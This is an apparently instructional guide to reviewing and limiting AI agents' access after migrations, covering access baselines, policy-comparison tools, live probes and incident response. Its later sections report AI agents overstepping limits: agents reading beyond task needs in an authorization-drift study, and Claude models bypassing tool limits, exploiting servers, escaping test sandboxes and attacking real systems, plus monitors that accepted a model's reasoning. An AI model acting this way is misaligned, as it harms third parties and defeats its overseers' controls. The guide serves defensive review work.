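If reviews happen every 90 days and reviewers notice half of the problems, it takes an average of 45 + 90 = 135 days to catch a problem. Doubling the number of reviews doesn't help if it makes reviewers much less careful. With reviews every 45 days and reviewers who notice only one problem in five, the average would be about 200 days.

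Reviewers need to see only the differences between an agent's access and its baseline. A company might have 20 agents, each with 60 entries in its baseline, and make 50 changes a year that each affect four agents. Fully reviewing the affected agents after every change would mean reading 50 × 4 × 60 = 12,000 entries a year, nearly all of them unchanged. Quarterly reviews of every agent would mean reading 4,800. If one change in five widens an agent's access, by six entries on average, reviewers who see only the differences would have 60 new entries to judge in a year.

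These numbers are invented, and the saving shrinks when the difference is large. After a migration, for example, every table may have a new name, so every entry may look new. Grouping the entries by cause helps. For the 50 tables that Snowflake's default opened to the support agent, a person only has to think through one question, whether the agent's two old roles should be active.

There is little evidence on whether reviewers should see the full access list or only what changed. None of the standards above gives a figure for how often reviewers approve access they haven't examined, or compares reviewers who see the full list with those who see only the changes. WithPCI lists missed reviews and missing evidence of review as common pitfalls, but these are failures to hold or document a review, and don't cover reviewers who approve access without examining it. The case for showing only the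 changes rests on the size of the workload and the reasonable belief that people read short lists more carefully.

A company can test that belief on its own reviewers. Before sending out a list, it adds a few false entries that the reviewer should refuse, such as a payroll table for an agent that answers delivery questions. The entries exist only on the list, so no agent gains access. If reviewers refuse 11 of 20 planted entries in a year, c is about 0.55. Trying this with long and short lists would show whether short ones work better at that company.

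Reviewing only the changes in an agent's access misses access that was already excessive in the baseline, as well as access the agent no longer needs because its job has shrunk. Access can also build up through small approvals that each made sense at the time, until an agent that began with 12 tables has 40. The team therefore still needs an occasional full review of every agent, perhaps once a year, and more often for agents that handle sensitive records. The reviewer should compare the agent's access with what the sponsor approved at the previous full review, so that all the additions since then appear in one list.

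## Running the access review after the change

A full review starts once the change is finished. The reviewer takes a fresh record of the agent's access, compares it with the baseline, tests the result on the running systems, and gets a decision on every difference. The reviewer should not be the person who made the change, because people tend to test the parts they remember changing.

### The procedure

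1. Take a new record. Use the same fields and commands as in the baseline, and note any software version that has changed. Include the roles that every user holds automatically. Some systems take up to two hours to apply a permission change, so a record made minutes after the work ended may describe the old access.

2. Compute the access difference in both directions: what the agent can do now and couldn't before, and what it could do before and can't now.

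3. Mark each entry. "Intended" means that somebody approved the access before the change and the reviewer can point to the approval. "Unintended" means that the reviewer knows where the access came from and nobody approved it. "Unknown" means that nobody can explain it yet. Give every unknown entry to a named person with a deadline, because whatever caused it may have opened other access too.

4. Compare the old and new policies by tool, if one exists for the language they are written in. It can find differences that a careful reader would miss.

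5. Run live probes on every route, including routes that the change wasn't supposed to affect.

6. Have the data owner decide. This is the person who answers for the data, such as the head of finance for invoices. The sponsor explains why the agent needs an entry, and the data owner accepts or refuses it and writes down the reason. A sponsor can settle a small comparison alone, but in a full review the sponsor has an interest in a more capable agent.

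7. Replace the baseline. Do this last, after the team has removed the unintended access and run the comparison again. If the new record becomes the baseline too early, the next comparison will treat the mistake as normal.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a rule for agent policies that suits the sixth step. Two people must sign any change that widens agents' permissions before it takes effect, but one person can narrow them immediately and tell the others afterwards. The paper argues that a refusal creates no new security risk. That is mostly right, although some agents in the database trials described earlier responded to a refusal by guessing at other accounts.

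### Access gained and access lost

Let E₀ be the agent's effective access in the baseline and E₁ its effective access after the change. The two lists are

gained = E₁ − E₀

lost = E₀ − E₁

The second list is worth reading even when security is the only concern. A renamed table appears in both lists, once under each name, and matching the two entries keeps the data owner from reviewing an old permission as if it were new. When the agent is missing access, somebody may also be tempted to give it a broader role in a hurry.

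A single edit can both block an action the agent should be able to take and allow one it shouldn't. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example with single-use permissions. An agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system searches its permissions in that order. Deleting A and then B works. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and leaves no permission to delete B. The agent can also delete A twice, which nobody intended.

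The researchers wrote a checker for this and tested it on 51 edits of their own. It certified all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one. They stress that keeping the agent's work intact does not make an edit safe. In their report-sending application, raising the message limit broke nothing but allowed a second message where the task called for only one.

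A comparison should use whole entries, because a table's name can stay the same while its restrictions disappear. This Python code reads two records, each a list of entries with the fields described for the baseline:

```python
import json

def load(path):
    return {(e["identity"], e["action"], e["resource"], e["route"]): e["limits"]
            for e in json.load(open(path))}

old, new = load("baseline.json"), load("after_change.json")

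for key in new.keys() - old.keys():
    print("Gained:", *key)
for key in old.keys() - new.keys():
    print("Lost:", *key)
for key in old.keys() & new.keys():
    if old[key] != new[key]:
        print("Limits changed:", *key, old[key], "->", new[key])
```

Row counts change a little each month as customers join and leave, so the reviewer can have an administrator count the rows the agent should see today and compare the agent's own count with that figure.

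The conditions on an agent's access can also change. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a proposed control system for company agents, compares two versions of a policy by replaying stored test cases and sorting the results into newly allowed, newly denied and newly sent to a person for review. A case that moves from review to allowed deserves the same attention as new access, because the agent can now do alone what it used to need permission for.

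### Proving that a policy allows nothing new

An access policy is a set of rules that determine whether each possible request is allowed. Comparing two versions by reading them side by side is unreliable because one rule can cancel another. Testing every request is impossible when rules contain asterisks, which match an unlimited number of names.

The alternative is to turn each policy into a formula. Let Old(r) be true if the old policy allows the request r, and New(r) be true if the new one does. The new policy allows nothing that the old one refused if no request r satisfies

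New(r) and not Old(r)

A solver, a program that works out whether a formula can be true, searches for a request that the new policy allows and the old one denied. If it finds one, the reviewer has an example of new access. If it proves that none exists, the proof covers every request the policy language can express, including ones nobody thought to test.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, an early tool for comparing policies. Its example is a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. Margrave takes two versions of a policy written in XACML, a standard language for access rules, and lists the requests whose outcome differs between them.

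In the main example for Margrave, a tool that compares two versions of an access policy, a university let lecturers assign grades and then added a role for teaching assistants. A careless edit gave the assistants all of a lecturer's rights. Margrave listed eight kinds of request that the new policy allowed and the old one did not, and four of them involved final grades. An administrator who expected no change to final grades would notice the error without having written a rule about it beforehand. The tool did not rank new permissions above new refusals, because some edits are meant to make something public. It handled only part of the XACML policy language and left out complicated conditions.

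Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, which Amazon built to compare AWS access policies. They compare two policies for a folder of exam papers. One lets students read the exam, and teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The other lets everyone read the whole folder but bars students from the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first allows. The reverse proof fails because the second policy, despite its explicit ban, would let anybody on the internet open a class roster saved in the same folder. AWS uses this kind of comparison to detect public storage, by checking whether a customer's policy is more permissive than a special policy that lets in anonymous users.

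Customers can compare an existing policy with a new one using AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, which returns PASS or FAIL. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets users start and stop virtual machines that have the user's name in an "Owner" tag. The new policy lists the same two actions without that condition, and the check returns FAIL, although comparing the action names alone would have found no difference.

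PASS means that the new policy allows no new access, while FAIL means only that it "might". *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) explains that Zelkova's method is sound but not complete, so its proofs are reliable but some of its alarms may be false. A person therefore has to check each FAIL.

A team can compare each new version of a policy with a fixed reference policy that sets the most access anyone may grant, rather than with the previous version. For an agent, the natural reference is its approved access written as a policy. Because the reference doesn't change, small edits can't add up to excess access unnoticed. AWS's example runs the check automatically on each proposed edit and posts any failure as a comment for the person who has to approve it. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, AWS charges for each check for new access, and separate checks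 cover named actions and public access.

Amazon designed Cedar, a newer open-source policy language, so that programs could analyse it more fully. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four possible results of comparing two policies: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, and incomparable, which means each policy allows something the other refuses. The result to expect after a migration is incomparable, so reviewers need to read both lists of differences.

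AWS uses Cedar in its Bedrock AgentCore service, where a gateway checks each agent's tool calls against a policy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that lets an agent give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Somebody then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. A comparison of the old and new versions returns "More permissive", even though the change adds a condition, because an order for 73 limited-edition items used to be refused the discount and now gets it.

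Torlak reports computer-checked proofs that five Cedar analyses, including the one that tests whether two policies are equivalent, are both sound and complete. If such an analysis reports new access, a request exists that shows it. The proofs cover a model written in the proof language Lean, and they assume that the solver is correct and the data is well formed. AWS's service runs a translation into another language, which AWS engineers test against the model daily with random inputs.

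A result of "more permissive" doesn't show whether the new policy allows one extra request or a million. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework that adds a quantitative measure to such comparisons, which would help a reviewer with dozens of changed policies decide where to start.

### What a policy comparison leaves out

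These proofs cover only the text of policies, but much of an agent's access depends on things outside that text. The comparison can therefore miss any of the four ways access widens.

| How access widens | When comparing policies finds it | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A grant gains power | Somebody edited the policy | The vendor made an existing action or key do more |
| New data falls under an old grant | Never | The text, such as "everything in this folder", is the same before and after |
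| A restriction is lost | The restriction was a condition in the policy | It was a filter in a tool, or a row-level policy that no longer applies to the table |
| A second route opens | The same policy governs both routes | The route has its own rules, or leads to a search index, export or cache |

The row about new data follows from how the proof works. If a colleague creates `reports-payroll` under the earlier Amazon policy for names that begin with `reports-`, the check correctly returns PASS because the policy always allowed requests for a storage area with that name, even though those requests now return salaries.

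AWS (2025) also added a broader analysis that identifies which users and roles within an organisation can reach chosen storage areas and databases. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, it combines the policies on the user, the data and the organisation to work out a user's or role's total effective permissions. If the company had selected `reports-payroll` for monitoring, the agent's role would appear in the findings.

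However, somebody has to select each resource for Access Analyzer to check, and it covers only three of Amazon's data services and only organisations with up to 70,000 users and roles. It scans daily, and AWS warns that the tool occasionally isn't notified of a policy change, which delays its findings. An empty list of findings on the afternoon of a migration is therefore weak evidence that the migration opened no new access. The tool doesn't check Snowflake warehouses, SharePoint libraries or the agent's memory.

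*Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides by Margrave's developers, similarly gives "Don't analyze policies in isolation" as a principle, because a policy exists alongside a system. Even a perfect comparison of every policy would miss a fault in the code that enforces them, like the one in Copilot Chat. Finding such a fault requires sending a request to the running system.

### Live probes

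The reviewer should write down the expected answer to each live probe before sending it, because an unexpected success is easy to explain away afterwards.

It is safest to test with planted marker records, which contain invented data and a phrase that appears nowhere else. For the support agent, the team could add two fictional customers to the customer table, one belonging to the support desk and one to another desk. Of the two, the agent's search should return only the support desk's customer. Finding that customer confirms that the query works, as the unlabelled message did in the Copilot test.

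*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) sketches a stricter test for agents that search documents. A user and an agent, both limited to finance material, ask about salary data in a collection that holds a restricted human resources document. The test passes if the results omit the document and the audit log records the refusal. The log entry shows that access control, rather than a misspelt search term, kept the document out. Where a system records refusals, the reviewer should look for the entry each time.

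Markers need to be stored where real data is stored. A marker file with its own permissions doesn't test access to files that inherit permissions from a folder, so the team should save at least one of each kind. It should also keep a list of the markers so that the fictional customers don't receive invoices or appear in the annual figures.

Probes have to go through each route in turn. For most agents the list includes:

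- each tool the agent has, since a filter may exist in one tool and be missing from another;
- older interfaces and addresses that still accept the credential;
- search indexes, caches, exports and the agent's own memory;
- direct calls with the credential, if the agent can run its own code;
- other agents to which it can pass work, which may hold credentials of their own.

If the agent runs with its users' access rights, the reviewer repeats the probes for the users listed in the baseline, including the one with the widest access.

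A script should send these requests through the agent's tools with the agent's credential, because the review tests what the database allows. If the reviewer types a request into the agent's chat window instead, the result also depends on the model. A well-behaved model may refuse to look up another desk's customer even though the database would return the record, and an attacker's prompt might get past that refusal.

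Actions that change data need more care. The team should test the right to delete on a planted record and the right to send email by writing to a test mailbox. If an action has no harmless target, as with deleting a whole database, the team can test it on a copy with the same roles, though the copy may differ from the original.

A reviewer can build the list of probes from the results of a policy comparison. *Automated test generation for access control policies via change-impact analysis* (Martin and Xie) presents a tool that generates test requests from the differences between two versions of a policy. A reviewer can do the same by hand, turning each unintended entry in the "gained" list into a request that must fail after the fix and each restriction in the baseline into a request that must fail now.

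### What 300 refusals prove

Planted markers can miss a fault that affects only some records, so a reviewer can also request a random sample of the real records the agent must not see. Suppose an agent can look up archived letters one at a time by number, but must not be able to open any of the 200,000 letters in a closed archive. The reviewer requests 300 of those letters at random, and the system refuses every request.

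Some letters may still be open. If a share p of them is open, the chance that n random requests all miss the open ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of seeing no events in n trials to 5% and solving for p, the chance of an event in each trial, gives roughly 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had done a series of operations without a complication and were inclined to call the risk zero. The rule gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for p and works for n above 30.

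For 300 refusals, the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, so up to about 2,000 of the 200,000 letters could still be open. If exactly 1% were open, a run of 300 refusals would happen about one time in 20.

| Random requests, all refused | Share that could still be open | Letters out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |

A random sample is good at detecting a filter that has failed completely but poor at finding a few exposed records. If 20 letters were open, 300 random requests would miss all of them about 97% of the time. One successful request is enough to show that the agent has access it shouldn't, and the reviewer can then stop sampling and look for the cause.

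The rule also assumes a random draw from the whole archive, but access faults tend to cluster. In Copilot Chat, only two mail folders were affected, so a sample of 300 inbox messages would have revealed nothing about drafts. Dividing the records by folder, owner or migration date and sampling each group is better, though the limit for each group then depends on the number of requests made in that group.

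Counting the records an agent can see is better than sampling them, where the agent's access route allows it. One query for the number of customers visible to the agent covers every row in the table. Sampling suits routes that return one record at a time, such as a lookup tool or an old API, and search tools that return only the ten best matches.

### The support agent after its upgrade

The support agent's baseline includes 12 tables, a limit of 8,000 of the customer table's 200,000 rows, and two roles that the account holds but the agent can't use. Suppose the company's Snowflake warehouse is upgraded one weekend, and three things change.

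The upgrade activates every role an account holds, so the agent can read 62 tables instead of 12, as in the earlier Snowflake example (12 + 30 + 25 − 5, since "support" and "reporting" share 5 tables). The team also rebuilds the customer table under its old name that weekend, with a command that keeps the table's permissions but drops its row-level policy, so the agent can now read the records of all 200,000 customers. The vendor also gives every role the right to send email, as Snowflake plans to do in January 2027.

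On Monday an administrator compares the names of the tables the agent can read with those in the baseline and finds 50 new ones. The comparison doesn't show that the customer table's row limit is missing, because the table's name is on both lists. It also leaves out the agent's right to send email, because it covers only tables.

Other quick checks do worse. Comparing the "support" role's permissions before and after the change shows no difference, because access to the new tables came through the other two roles and the email right came through a role that everyone holds. Comparing the text of the row-level policy shows no difference either, although the policy no longer applies to the customer table.

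| Check | 50 new tables | Lost row limit | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table names | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Permissions of the "support" role | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Text of the row-level policy | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Full new record, compared entry by entry | Found | Found | Found |

The reviewer goes through the full record and marks each entry. Access to the 50 tables is marked unintended because it has a single cause, explained in the upgrade notes, and nobody approved it. The email permission is also marked unintended. Access to the customer rows is first marked unknown because no one remembers changing the policy. An administrator traces the missing policy to the rebuild, then checks every other table rebuilt by the same job in case any of them had a policy too.

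Next come the probes, sent by a script through the agent's query tool.

| Request | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the planted customer on the support desk | Found | Found |
| Find the planted customer on another desk | Not found | Found |
| Count the customers | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| Read an invoice table | Refused | Allowed |
| Send a message to a test mailbox | Refused | Message arrived |
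| Sign in with the agent's credential from outside the private network | Refused | Refused |

Before the test, it was unclear whether the query tool could send an email, because it accepts only read queries. The test showed that the tool enforces this by rejecting any statement that changes a table. Sending an email doesn't change a table, so the tool allows it. The record alone would not have settled this.

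The head of finance, who answers for the billing tables, refuses the access, since a support agent has no reason to read them. The reporting tables raise the question the company had put off when it made the baseline, whether a monthly job still needs the spare roles. The query log settles it. The job has used "reporting" every month and "billing" not once in the past year. The administrator gives the job a service account of its own and then runs:

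```sql
REVOKE ROLE billing FROM USER support_agent;
REVOKE ROLE reporting FROM USER support_agent;
ALTER USER support_agent SET DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES = ();

ALTER TABLE customers ADD ROW ACCESS POLICY support_rows ON (desk);
```

The third line isn't needed today, since the account has only one role left, but it protects the agent if somebody adds another. Removing "billing" also matters for the row limit. If the policy exempts billing staff, as in the wording shown earlier, restoring the policy while that role was still active would have left all 200,000 rows visible.

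For email, the administrator turns off the vendor's new default, which nobody at the company uses yet. The agent then needs a new session and token, because any issued over the weekend may still carry the rights it had before the fix. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* includes this step in undoing any faulty policy, with operators restoring the earlier rules and revoking all tokens issued under the bad ones.

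The reviewer takes another record and compares it with the original baseline. Comparing it with Monday's record would show only that things had improved.

| | Baseline | After the upgrade | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables the agent can read | 12 | 62 | 12 |
| Customer rows | 8,000 | 200,000 | 8,000 |
| Sending email | No | Yes | No |
| Spare roles held | 2, inactive | 2, active | None |
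| Right to send email held | No | Yes | Yes, inactive |

Two differences from the baseline remain. The spare roles are gone, as intended. The email right is still attached to the role that everyone holds, because switching off the default doesn't remove it. The reviewer sends all six probes again, and this time each gives the expected result. The data owners then sign. The new baseline lists the email right as held but inactive, along with the setting that keeps it inactive, and the team files the old baseline beside it.

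### How a failed review looks

A bad review can still produce a file that looks complete. For the same upgrade, the file might contain a list of 62 tables all marked "approved", a page of probe results and a signature.

The approvals don't include reasons, so the entries for the customer table and an invoice table look the same. Next year's reviewer can't tell whether the head of finance considered the invoices or clicked through the list. A reason like "needed for work" is hardly better. A usable reason names a task, such as looking up the customer who is asking, so that someone can later check whether the agent still does it. Sixty-two approvals in four minutes also suggest that the reviewer didn't consider each entry.

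The probe results may come from the wrong account. If the administrator sent the requests while signed in as an administrator, every forbidden request succeeded, and the administrator put that down to having wide rights. If administrators are exempt from the row limit, the customer count would have been 200,000 before the upgrade as well, so the figure raised no suspicion. Testing from an ordinary employee's account causes the opposite error, because the system may refuse that employee things it would give the agent. Each result should therefore include the identity that the system itself reports. In Snowflake, one query returns it:

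```sql
SELECT CURRENT_USER(), CURRENT_ROLE(), CURRENT_SECONDARY_ROLES();
```

After a migration or an API release, it is easy to test only the new route, because that is what the project delivered. At ServiceNow, the newer interface required an account, but the older chatbot interface let callers without one start the same agents. A test of only the newer interface would have missed this. The file should list every route from the baseline with its test result, left blank if nobody tested that route.

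Some files contain no refusals because the reviewer asked the agent to do its usual jobs and stopped when it succeeded. Zhou and Zhang point out that completing a task does not prove that an agent stayed within the authority its user gave it. The support agent would have answered customers' questions well that Monday even with all 62 tables open.

A team that finds any of these faults in a past review should compare the agent's current access with the last baseline it trusts, because the record from the faulty review may already include the mistake.

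## Limiting agents until the review is done, and acting on its findings

Between the weekend upgrade and Monday's fixes, the support agent kept running and could read 62 tables and every customer's record. The company could have limited the agent to its old access until the reviewer had finished. Because it didn't, the company also has to find out whether the agent used the new access.

### Ways to hold an agent at its old access

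| Limit | What it costs | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Its work stops, or people do it by hand | Anyone else who uses its credential |
| Let it read but not change anything | People carry out the changes it proposes | Reading, so newly exposed records stay exposed |
| Allow only named tables, tools and addresses | Someone updates the list when names change | A lost row limit inside a named table, or a route the list doesn't cover |
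| Issue a narrow credential that expires in an hour | Long jobs can fail halfway | A role that has grown since the last credential, or an older key within reach |
| Move a few agents first | Both systems run for longer | Faults that affect only the other agents |
| Alert on the first use of a new resource | Staff answer false alarms | The first read, and extra rows in a familiar table |

Pausing the agent is the strongest limit if the pause covers its credential as well as its software. If an administrator only stops the program, the agent's account still works for anyone holding its key. The administrator should also disable the account and end its open sessions. Before restarting the agent, the administrator should check its queued jobs, because a weekend's worth may otherwise start at once.

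Running an agent read-only prevents damage like the PocketOS deletion, but it does little to prevent disclosure. The support agent was already limited to read queries when it gained its new access.

An allow list works best at a point every route must pass through, such as the database or the network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a strict version for tests of its models' hacking skills. The tests should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's own API. A limit inside a single tool is easier to get round. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models used URL-shortening services to get past a limit in a tool that fetches web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site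 Limits During Internal Tests*, the tool limited the length of addresses to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks.

If credentials expire after an hour, the company can end an agent's access within an hour by no longer issuing them. But an agent that renews its credential automatically gets whatever its role allows at that moment, so on the Sunday of the upgrade each new session would have opened with access to 62 tables. To keep the agent at its old access, the credential itself has to list the 12 tables.

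Moving a few agents first reveals only the faults those agents encounter. If a company has 20 agents and a migration fault affects five of them, two agents picked at random will both be unaffected 55% of the time (15/20 × 14/19). Picking agents with different roles and tools is better than picking at random. Moving a few agents first does not help when a vendor's change reaches every account at once.

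An alert on first use arrives after the agent has read the data. After a migration it may also go off for every renamed table, so somebody should load the translated names beforehand. A stricter version holds the request until a person approves it. Anthropic now uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, in its hacking tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape the environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

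Such a monitor should judge the agent's request, not its explanation. In a September assessment, Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts of earlier incidents. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case because they accepted its conclusion that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed.

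During a planned weekend change, it is usually worth pausing any agent that can change data or read sensitive records. Nobody can time a pause for a vendor's unannounced change, so those agents also need an allow list that is always in force.

### An instruction as the limit

The easiest limit to set is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "Use only these 12 tables until Tuesday." Instructions do change what agents do. *Overeager Coding Agents* covered about 7,500 runs of four coding products, according to *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. In the study's comparison tests, Anthropic's Claude Code went beyond the request 17.1% of the time without a sentence requiring the user's consent, and never with one.

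An instruction's effect can fade as an agent works. Anthropic's researchers replayed a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when the reminder was one turn old, and in 40% when it was three turns old. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The model was already in the middle of an attack, unlike a support agent doing routine work, but Anthropic found the same pattern in two other incidents. An agent that runs for days should at least get the instruction again with each new task, and preferably with each tool result.

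An instruction also rules out only the actions its author thought of. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal reports that its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

The wording of limits matters too, because a claim about an agent's access can become false without anybody editing it. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the support agent's instructions had said "You can see only your own desk's customers", that would have been true on the Friday and false by Sunday, and the agent would have had a reason to treat every record it found as belonging to its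 own desk.

### Agents that read more than the task needs

Often nobody will have written an instruction about the new access, because nobody knows it exists. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested what agents do without such an instruction. They use "authorization drift" to mean an agent exceeding its authority while pursuing its user's goal, with no attacker involved.

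The researchers built 648 simulated tasks in seven fields, including finance and cloud computing. Each task can be finished by a permitted route but also has an unauthorised shortcut that looks useful. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. An agent that drifts also searches the customer's private history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The team tested 13 models over 25,207 runs and counted a run as drifting if it included any of the forbidden calls listed for that task.

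| Model | Finished the task | Drifted | Finished without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Every model that finished more than 90% of its tasks drifted in at least 43% of runs. The models that drifted least finished fewer tasks, so they may have drifted less partly because they didn't get far enough to do so. Drifting was rarely necessary, since at least one run finished without it on 86% of the tasks analysed.

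Reading too much data was the most common form of drift, and it usually happened in the first half of a run. One possible remedy, having the agent plan its steps before carrying them out, cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%.

These figures don't measure how often deployed agents overstep, because the researchers kept a task only if the agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found that the permitted route looked workable in only 70% of them. Explicit bans were only one of four kinds of boundary, and many boundaries were professional norms that nobody had stated to the agent. The test did not include the strongest models released since the spring.

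The study is more useful as evidence about unused access. In each task, the tools allowed the shortcut, and a detail in an earlier result made it look like the natural next step. Migrated records contain many such details, such as a note that a customer's full history is in another table. If the upgrade has opened that table, an agent may well read it, so the limit should be in place before the agent restarts.

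### When a change takes access away

A migration also removes access, and an agent that can't finish its task may look for a substitute, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. In most of the behaviour described in Anthropic's October report, Claude likewise couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Search Engine Journal describes several of the cases, which happened on real websites during tests and internal use:

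- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run commands there and completed the calculation.
- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and queried the map's server directly for data that normally costs a fee.
- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after it lost its practice copy, which either failed to load or closed when the model shut it by accident.

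On 25 October Anthropic added that Claude had got past a paywall to access Georgia's aggregate voter counts without human authorisation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall*. The company said Claude had not entered the state's voter registration system.

Anthropic judges the real-world impact of the October cases to be minimal. The property map data and the Georgia data were public. The cases come from one company's models, so they don't show how often similar cases occur with agents elsewhere. Still, many of them began with an unclear or impossible task, and a badly planned migration creates many impossible tasks.

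The closest parallel comes from one of Anthropic's hacking tests. Partway through the task, the test environment automatically shut down the machine that the model was supposed to attack. The model went looking for it, reached the public internet and broke into unrelated companies' systems. Anthropic later replayed the run with one change to the instructions. If the model thought a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of finding that the machine was gone.

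That is an easy precaution for any agent whose systems are about to move. Its instructions can name a person to tell when a source is missing, and state that reporting the problem counts as finishing the job. The reviewer should also give each entry on the "lost" list an owner and a deadline, as on the "gained" list. Either the agent gets a narrow permission that restores the access, or somebody removes the task that depended on it. Otherwise a scheduled agent will be given the same impossible task every night.

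### Told there was no internet

The hacking tests are also the best-documented case of an agent whose stated access differed from its actual access. Anthropic tests its models with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model tries to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. In the exercises built by one partner, Irregular, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. This was a configuration error, not a migration, but a migration can also leave people mistaken about what an agent can reach.

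In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the roughly one hour it was available, 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

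On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its past runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not detected anything.

That search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

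In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it thought had believed they were in a simulation. Its September assessment adds biased reasoning and recklessness to the explanation. When shown each piece of evidence from its own run separately, Mythos 5 judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The false statement in the prompt therefore doesn't fully explain the incidents, though Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four.

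The company now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. An ordinary company can do the same with a few live probes that run each time an agent starts:

```python
import sys

if not permitted_request():
    sys.exit("The probes aren't working, so a refusal proves nothing.")

for request in forbidden_requests:
    if request():                      # True if the system answered
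        sys.exit(f"Unapproved access: {request.__name__}")

start_agent()
```

An agent that runs for weeks without restarting needs the same probes on a timer.

### When the review finds unintended access

1. Close the access. Save the current settings and any logs that will soon expire, then remove the permission, restore the filter or block the route, and end the agent's open sessions. Check whether other agents gained the same access. If a proper fix will take days, pause the agent. Anthropic stopped its tests when it first saw signs of internet access, a day before it had identified the incidents.

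2. Establish from logs whether the agent used it. The period to search runs from the change to the moment the access closed. It's best to use the logs of the system that holds the data, since the agent's own logs may omit calls made outside its usual tools. With the log and the baseline in one database, and invented times for the support agent's weekend, the search could look like this:

```sql
SELECT resource, MIN(requested_at) AS first_use, COUNT(*) AS requests
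FROM access_log
WHERE identity = 'support-agent'
  AND requested_at BETWEEN '2026-11-14 22:00' AND '2026-11-16 16:00'
  AND resource NOT IN
      (SELECT resource FROM baseline WHERE identity = 'support-agent')
GROUP BY resource;
```

The result would include any of the 50 new tables that the agent opened, but not the customer table, which the agent was always allowed to read. For that table, the reviewer has to check the queries and how many rows each one returned. A query that returned 40,000 customers can't have been limited to 8,000. The missed transcripts at Anthropic are a reason to record which logs the search covered, so that someone can later see what it left out.

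3. Remove what the agent copied. Derived copies may remain in search indexes, reports and the agent's memory. For each record the agent read, list the places it could write to during that period. Deleting single entries from an agent's memory is unreliable, because a summary may contain a salary without the word "salary". Restoring the memory from before the change is safer, though it loses two days of legitimate notes. Keep one sealed copy for the investigation. Then search for a distinctive phrase from the exposed data, under the agent's own identity.

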